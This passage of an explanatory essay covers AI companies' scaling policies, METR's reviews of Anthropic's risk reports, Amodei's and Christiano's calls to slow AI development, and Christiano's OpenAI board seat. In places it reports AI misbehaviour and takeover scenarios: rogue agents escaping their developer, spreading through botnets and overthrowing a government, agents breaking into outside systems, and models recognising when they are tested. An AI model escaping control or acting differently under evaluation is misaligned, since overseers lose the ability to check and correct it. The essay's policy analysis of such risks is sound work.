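The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic withdrew the promise when keeping it might soon have become burdensome. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automated AI research, but said that reaching the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because it wanted to be honest about the problem before its models reached the higher levels.

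People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its commitments. Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that employees had told him so more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

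Anthropic said it had not reached a point where the old policy required it to stop, and it had always said it would revise the policy. But companies make commitments in advance so that they will keep them when doing so becomes difficult, and a company that can withdraw a promise before then has not committed itself to much. Campos had warned in 2023 that competition would give every company an excuse to continue. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had written that whether it adopted its own protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

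The new policy does require more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and give most of its staff an unredacted copy. If its decision to continue depends heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

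This resembles METR's 2023 escape clause, except that METR meant its clause as a last resort. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which every company can do with or without a policy.

### Did voluntary policies lead to law?

The commitments did influence some laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Anthropic lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as other examples of governments adopting this approach. Companies can use the EU code to show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable.

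OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, and says its approach draws on METR's proposal for RSPs. METR (2025) also published a template for such documents, based mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53 and the common elements of existing company policies. METR warned that following the template would not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level.

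The legal documents cover some disasters that are smaller than those in the voluntary documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework covers the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Christiano was right that voluntary policies would give governments something to build on, but it is less clear that they led to effective regulation. SB 53 lets companies write and change their own frameworks, as long as they publish and explain the changes. It did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the documents they write for regulators separate from their voluntary policies, so a promise in a voluntary policy does not automatically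 become a legal duty.

Critics had feared that companies would design their own supervision. That concern returned in October 2026, when a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

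Nobody can say what would have happened without RSPs. Governments might have passed stricter laws if companies had not offered an alternative, or they might have passed no laws at all. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain much traction in the federal government, which suggests that voluntary policies had not created much momentum there.

### What did METR find when it checked Anthropic's claims?

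Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a detailed case that the danger from its models was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed, so its case depended heavily on the models not being dangerous in the first place.

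In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

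This is a serious problem for an RSP, which is supposed to keep protections ahead of a model's abilities. If the main reason to think a model is safe is that it can't do great harm, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need better protections or better evidence of alignment, and METR doubted that it had either.

METR's review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

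METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and an informed outsider could thus disagree about whether the same models had passed a limit, as Anthropic's experience with biology had suggested.

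METR published the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since details of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But removing the evidence also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about AI risk.

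Christiano had predicted that voluntary commitments would probably lack adequate oversight. METR's reviews are a clear improvement on 2023, when no outsider had this kind of access. But METR could not make Anthropic stop, and Anthropic still decided how much evidence other people could see.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should make AI more capable at a slower rate. He thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. He worried that within 6–12 months, a similar group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

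Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous AI from models that weak. He compared it to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano had also thought time was more valuable close to the danger, but he still thought an ideal pause in 2023 would be safest.

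Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This addresses one of Christiano's oldest criticisms of its policy, that outsiders had no good way to check its security and safety work.

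In November, Amodei (2026) added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and government power to block dangerous models. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

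That is also a conditional commitment, but a much vaguer one than Anthropic made in 2023. The first policy listed test results that would require stronger protections, so outsiders could at least compare them with the rule. The condition now depends on what Anthropic believes, and Amodei did not say what evidence would change that belief.

Others questioned whether Amodei should have so much influence over the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted Amodei's hope that Anthropic could lead a "race to the top" on safety. He thought Anthropic also drew other companies into a race towards superintelligence,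 and that even its own safety standards were far too low.

The AI Futures Project, which wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, tried to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. One would make developers wait 60–90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland, who wrote the group's response, estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

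Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expected delays of about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic also delayed one pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. A company that keeps improving its algorithms while it waits can make up most of the lost time, so under the group's model this would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland thought this figure was slightly too low.

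These are median results from a speculative model, and Lifland stressed how uncertain they are. If they are roughly right, the first voluntary steps would gain weeks, not the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland thought even a year or two would be too little. He expected that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

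Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about which rule to use. Amodei would block models that reach certain abilities unless safety and security have improved to match, which is close to making Christiano's 2023 idea law. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a company's safety argument is good enough. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. He expects many disputed decisions, but thinks this would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

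## Why did he join OpenAI's board while urging a slowdown?

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 because he thought AI developers could greatly reduce the danger on their own, and he wanted to help OpenAI do so. Two months later he argued that the leading companies should stop improving their algorithms. These positions are compatible, but the board seat gives him little formal power to bring about such a stop. Some people who share his fears also think the seat will make him less frank about OpenAI.

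### What he joined

OpenAI consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company's shares, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint and replace all the company's directors. When Christiano joined, nine people sat on both boards, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both.

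Christiano has a vote only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining both the Foundation's board and the company's, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, is also only an observer on the company's board.

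He kept his advisory post in the US government but recused himself there from everything concerning OpenAI, which removes an obvious conflict of interest. He also recused himself from all model evaluations, which is a loss for the government because they were a large part of his work.

In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thought reaching that level would take coordination within and between countries. But he also thought that leading developers could do a lot on their own to improve the situation, and that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well to the challenge.

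He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He added that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the problem. Outsiders cannot check that remark, so by his own standard they should not give it much weight.

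The Foundation presented the appointment as a way to bring in a critic. It called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. OpenAI also had a reputational reason to want him. A respected critic on the board makes a company look more careful whether or not he changes anything, and Ammon News reports that OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny of its safety procedures after its agents had broken into outside computer systems.

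### What can the committee stop?

The committee started with much less authority. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became chair.

A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025, sets out the committee's present powers. The committee can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to this authority. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that the committee has the final say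 on releases such as Astra. At that point Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

One reader of Christiano's statement had never heard of a board committee with this power and thought it would be strong evidence that OpenAI's governance had some force. But the reader pointed out that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and running it inside the company, before any release.

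The takeover scenario Christiano described on the Dwarkesh Podcast supports this objection. The mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A group of rogue agents gains effective control of the company that built them and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. The company never releases a model in this scenario, so a veto over releases would not prevent the takeover.

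The committee might still be able to help, because it can require protective measures, which would include limiting what agents may do inside OpenAI or monitoring them more closely. But the strongest measure named in the memorandum's clause on the committee's authority is halting a release, not halting training or research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does restrict the development of the most dangerous models, though OpenAI can rewrite it.

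Another reader doubted that formal powers would matter, because "the company can just ignore its governance mechanisms". OpenAI's history gives this some support. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. But delaying one model is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, so staff would have less reason to revolt.

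The committee also needs to know what the company is doing. One reader asked whether the board could employ safety researchers who work for the nonprofit rather than the company. This may matter more than the wording of the veto, because a committee that learns about a model only from the people who want to release it will rarely find a reason to stop them.

### Why slow down before the danger is clear?

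Christiano made his case for a slowdown in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 and then, speaking as a private citizen, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. His first point was that there might be little time to react. Gibbs reports that he described AI going from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in just a few months. He thought there was a reasonable chance that within a year or two, progress would start to look so risky that developers would want to slow down, and he worried that by then they would be unable to.

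"We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough", he told the audience. A made-up example shows what he meant. Suppose the first clear warning comes when AI is three months of full-speed progress away from being uncontrollable, and companies and governments need five months to agree on a stop and enforce it. They would stop two months too late. If development were already running at half speed, the same progress would take six months, and they would stop with a month to spare. Development has to be slower before the warning comes, because slowing it afterward would itself take five months.

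He concluded that developers should probably slow down immediately and stay slower until they had built "the infrastructure to slow down later". He did not want people to give up AI. He described a slowdown as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while people develop better safeguards.

On the podcast he also asked for a pause in algorithmic progress. Without one, a company that stopped training larger models could still use its AI systems to search for better algorithms. Those improvements would contribute to the intelligence explosion he fears, and the company could apply them all at once when it resumed training.

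Christiano's argument does not require certainty that the danger is close. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it was an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away. Someone who thinks such AI is probably years away can still agree that a slow response would be disastrous if they were wrong. But the same reasoning could justify a slowdown at almost any time, because people can always imagine better safety measures. Anyone arguing for a slowdown therefore needs to say specifically what is missing now, and Christiano's main answer was security.

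### How theft would take away the choice

In the podcast interview, Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies was not strong enough. If one of them built a very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons, he thought there was a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. In his summary, Patel names China as the likely thief. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might then see its models going wrong and still be unable to slow down, because if it stopped, a rival would continue from the same point.

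Suppose that completing an intelligence explosion at full speed carries a 40% risk of losing control, and that pausing halfway for six months of safety work would cut this to 20%. If somebody steals the system during the pause and carries on, the risk goes back to 40%. With a 10% chance of theft each month, there is a 47% chance of a theft during the pause, and the overall risk is about 29%, so nearly half the benefit of the safety work is lost. If better security reduces the monthly chance of theft to 1%, the overall risk falls to about 21%.

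Christiano wanted companies to protect their research secrets as well as their weights because stolen weights give a rival a finished model, while stolen research methods let it train its own models and keep improving them. The methods may also be harder to protect, since the weights of a large model fill many disks but an employee can remember a good idea. In either case, the thief still needs enough chips to use what it has taken, so a rival with far fewer chips would not catch up immediately.

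In Toronto he said this could lead the US government to conclude that further development was unsafe only after important technology had already reached an adversary. The government would then have to continue development it considered dangerous or stop while another country went on. According to Gibbs, he considered this one of the likeliest routes to "an extremely bad situation".

A pause also helps rivals who steal nothing, because they can catch up through their own research, so whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how long the security work takes. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor and needs four months to secure its work. If it pauses for that long and the competitor does not, it still has a lead of five months. If it presses on with a 50% chance of a theft that would erase its lead, its expected lead is four and a half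 months, slightly less than if it had paused. And if the theft happened, the company could not stop without falling behind when it most needed to stop. But if the security work took a year, the pause would use up the whole lead.

A year might be too short to achieve very strong security, since the RAND report that Anthropic cited found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state attackers. Christiano's proposal is much easier to defend if the aim is to make theft slow, expensive and likely to fail than if companies must wait until theft is impossible.

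Accounts of the interview differ on when the pause should end. In Patel's summary, companies may resume algorithmic progress once their weights and research secrets are secure. In Häggström's, the pause covers only "certain kinds" of algorithmic progress and lasts until security has substantially improved. Mowshowitz says the pause should last until both security and alignment are ready.

These conditions could produce very different pauses. Companies know a good deal about how to improve security, and money and government help would speed up the work, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a pause that waited for a solution might last many years. A pause that waited only for better security would make it possible to stop later, but people would still have to decide to do so.

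### What should companies and governments do?

Christiano's third lecture was about governing transformative AI. The AI Safety Foundation lists its subjects as scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation.

These match the steps he had set out in September, when he wrote that developers should openly share evidence about the risk and how well their protections work. Scientific oversight depends on this because independent experts cannot judge a safety argument without seeing the evidence. He also wanted developers to work towards common safety standards and to slow down when necessary.

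In Toronto, Christiano warned that an attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" among developers could create a race to the bottom. A common standard weakens that excuse, because a company that meets it can see who else does. It works less well against a developer that refuses to sign, so he also wanted governments to coordinate. They have some reason to agree, since an AI that nobody can control endangers whoever has it, including a country that stole it.

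He wants companies to guard their research secrets much more closely and also to share more evidence about risk, though, and these aims conflict. METR had already faced this problem when it assessed Anthropic, because much of the most informative evidence might also have helped rivals. A workable plan would therefore need to let outsiders whom everyone trusts see the secrets. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators nearly the same access as employees is one way to do that, but each additional person with access could also leak them.

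### What changed after 2023?

Christiano's call for a pause is a clear change from his October 2023 essay on responsible scaling policies, although much of the reasoning is the same.

| Question | October 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May a careful company continue? | Yes, if it has a good plan for noticing greater risk and responding to it | It should probably slow down immediately |
| What should make it stop? | Signs of dangerous abilities that its protections cannot handle | Being unable to stop safely later on |
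| When may it resume? | When its protections have caught up | When its weights and research secrets are secure |
| Are companies' own efforts enough? | No, governments should regulate | No, governments should coordinate at home and abroad |

The biggest change in Christiano's position is in what a company should do before anything has been proved. In 2023 he thought it could continue until a test gave it a reason to stop, but in 2026 he thought it should slow down until it had shown that it could stop if it had to. Some of his readers had asked for something similar in 2023, and he had answered that nobody could shift the burden of proof "by fiat". His later position does put more of the burden on developers, but he bases it on the speed of progress and the state of their security.

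He had also become less confident that people would notice danger in time, partly because AI systems could now recognise when they were being tested. He had always expected some warning signs before a catastrophe. But he now thought AI might go from moderate to overwhelming abilities in months, which would leave less time to confirm a warning and act on it.

In 2023, Christiano was ambivalent about a pause in Western countries alone, partly because some of the work would move elsewhere. In 2026 he treated the threat from foreign competitors as a reason to pause, because unprotected American research would reach them anyway. The older concern still applies, since a pause protects a company's lead only if it prevents more progress through theft than it allows through competitors' own research.

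The pause he wants is still conditional, and so is his hope for OpenAI. He has not called for a permanent ban, and he said in September that developers should slow down "as necessary". Outsiders could at least check the condition for resuming. Experts could try to break into a company's systems and report how far they got, which is much easier than showing that a superintelligence is aligned.

### Does the board seat compromise him?

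Many of the people who objected to the appointment also believe that AI could kill everyone. One safety researcher, who like Christiano had once been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley centre where many people in the field work. The researcher was "sad and disappointed", and said affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, "to behave in low-integrity ways".

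The researcher who resigned thought AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community over the previous decade, and that the community could not reliably improve the world until it understood how this had happened. That would first require an honest discussion of what the companies were doing, and the researcher saw Christiano's decision as a commitment not to have it. Since Christiano's worldview had influenced Constellation's strategy more than anyone else's, leaving Constellation seemed sensible to the researcher.

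Another commenter doubted that Christiano was still so influential. He had largely stopped posting on LessWrong and in Constellation's internal chat when he joined the government, so the commenter reasoned that he had already given up his public voice and might as well try to influence OpenAI. The commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to argue for good sense inside powerful institutions while others stay independent and speak freely. Someone else replied that it was "crazy" that people have to choose, and missed knowing what Christiano thought about new developments.

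The two sides are weighing different effects of his decision. Suppose OpenAI accounts for a third of Christiano's 15% risk over three years, or 5 percentage points. A director who reduced OpenAI's share by a twentieth would lower the total risk by a quarter of a point, an enormous achievement for one person. But if his example made other researchers slightly less willing to confront AI companies, and this raised the total risk by just a quarter of a point, it would cancel the gain. Nobody can measure either effect, so people's answers mostly reflect how much they trust OpenAI and how effective they think outside pressure is.

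Christiano's record offers some evidence that he can sit on a company's governing body and still criticise the company. He published his objections to Anthropic's scaling policy while serving on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he named OpenAI in his September 2026 statement as part of an industry that was not on track.

These statements only partly answer the researcher who resigned. Warning that AI is dangerous is different from saying what a particular company has done wrong, which Christiano expressly avoided in his September statement. His 2023 criticism of Anthropic is the better precedent because he said which parts of the company's rules were inadequate.

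#### Did he soften his language?

Christiano's LessWrong post included notes on how he would communicate in public, and readers discussed his explanation that he had written more softly than he would have if he were not a director. One reader found this funny because, in the preceding weeks, the *New York Times* had put stories about rogue AIs committing crimes on its front page and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The reader thought Christiano owed much of his career to being respectable, never sounding alarmed, and offering an optimistic alternative to people who did.

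A defender replied that the notes were useful because they let people work out what Christiano would otherwise have written. The defender also found the statement stark compared with Christiano's earlier writing, and thought the more immediate danger had probably affected his tone more than the board seat had. People who join a company's board usually accept some limits on what they say, and the defender thought it was an open question which limits were right here.

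They also argued about whether he had ever promoted optimism. Within the field, he had long been the main alternative to Yudkowsky. But even in his 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment, he wrote that he was "extremely unhappy" about a significant risk of trouble. The defender accepted that he had balanced Yudkowsky's pessimism among researchers, but not that he had reassured the public.

In November he said on the podcast that it would be "insane" to be six months away from AI systems able to overthrow the government. Being a director did not noticeably soften his language in that interview. It could still influence which subjects he avoids, and outsiders would not easily notice if it did.

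#### The agreement he signed in 2021

When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He did not discuss this publicly until readers raised it in response to his appointment.

It mattered because some of his supporters were relying on his willingness to speak up. One reader thought technical work for OpenAI was unethical but a place on its board was defensible. The reader trusted Christiano in particular to resign, and to say why, if he found he could not do any good. After learning about the agreement, the same reader said his silence was evidence that he would not speak up, and that the case for his appointment depended on his willingness to do so.

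A commenter then asked about the details of the agreement. According to a summary the commenter had read, it lasted for life, also forbade signers to interfere with OpenAI's relations with its staff and investors, and let the company make a signer's shares worthless for revealing that the agreement existed. If the summary was right, anyone who still held shares had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

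Christiano confirmed he had signed it but disagreed with the summary's legal and practical analysis. He said he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government in 2024 and none in September 2026. He also gave a timeline and explained why he had not mentioned it. The reader who had raised the doubt about whistleblowing found his reply "pretty reasonable".

Because he has no shares, OpenAI cannot threaten him in this way now. The terms also became public in May 2024, and OpenAI then said it would release most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. The earlier period is more awkward, because he published most of his essays on what AI companies should do between 2021 and 2024, when his readers did not know that he had promised not to disparage one of the largest. This does not show that he held anything back, but readers lacked a fact they needed to judge for themselves.

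### The researchers OpenAI fired in October

A month after Christiano joined the board, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in October 2026. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

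The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the committee will hear less from the people most likely to notice a problem. It could still veto releases, but it would know of fewer reasons to do so.

If OpenAI is right about the leak of sensitive information, the case is instead an example of the poor security that Christiano wants companies to fix. Outsiders cannot tell from the published accounts which description is more accurate. Either way, OpenAI's safety staff need to know in advance what they may tell an outside evaluator, and through which channels. The committee oversees both safety and security across OpenAI, so it could require the company to write and publish that rule.
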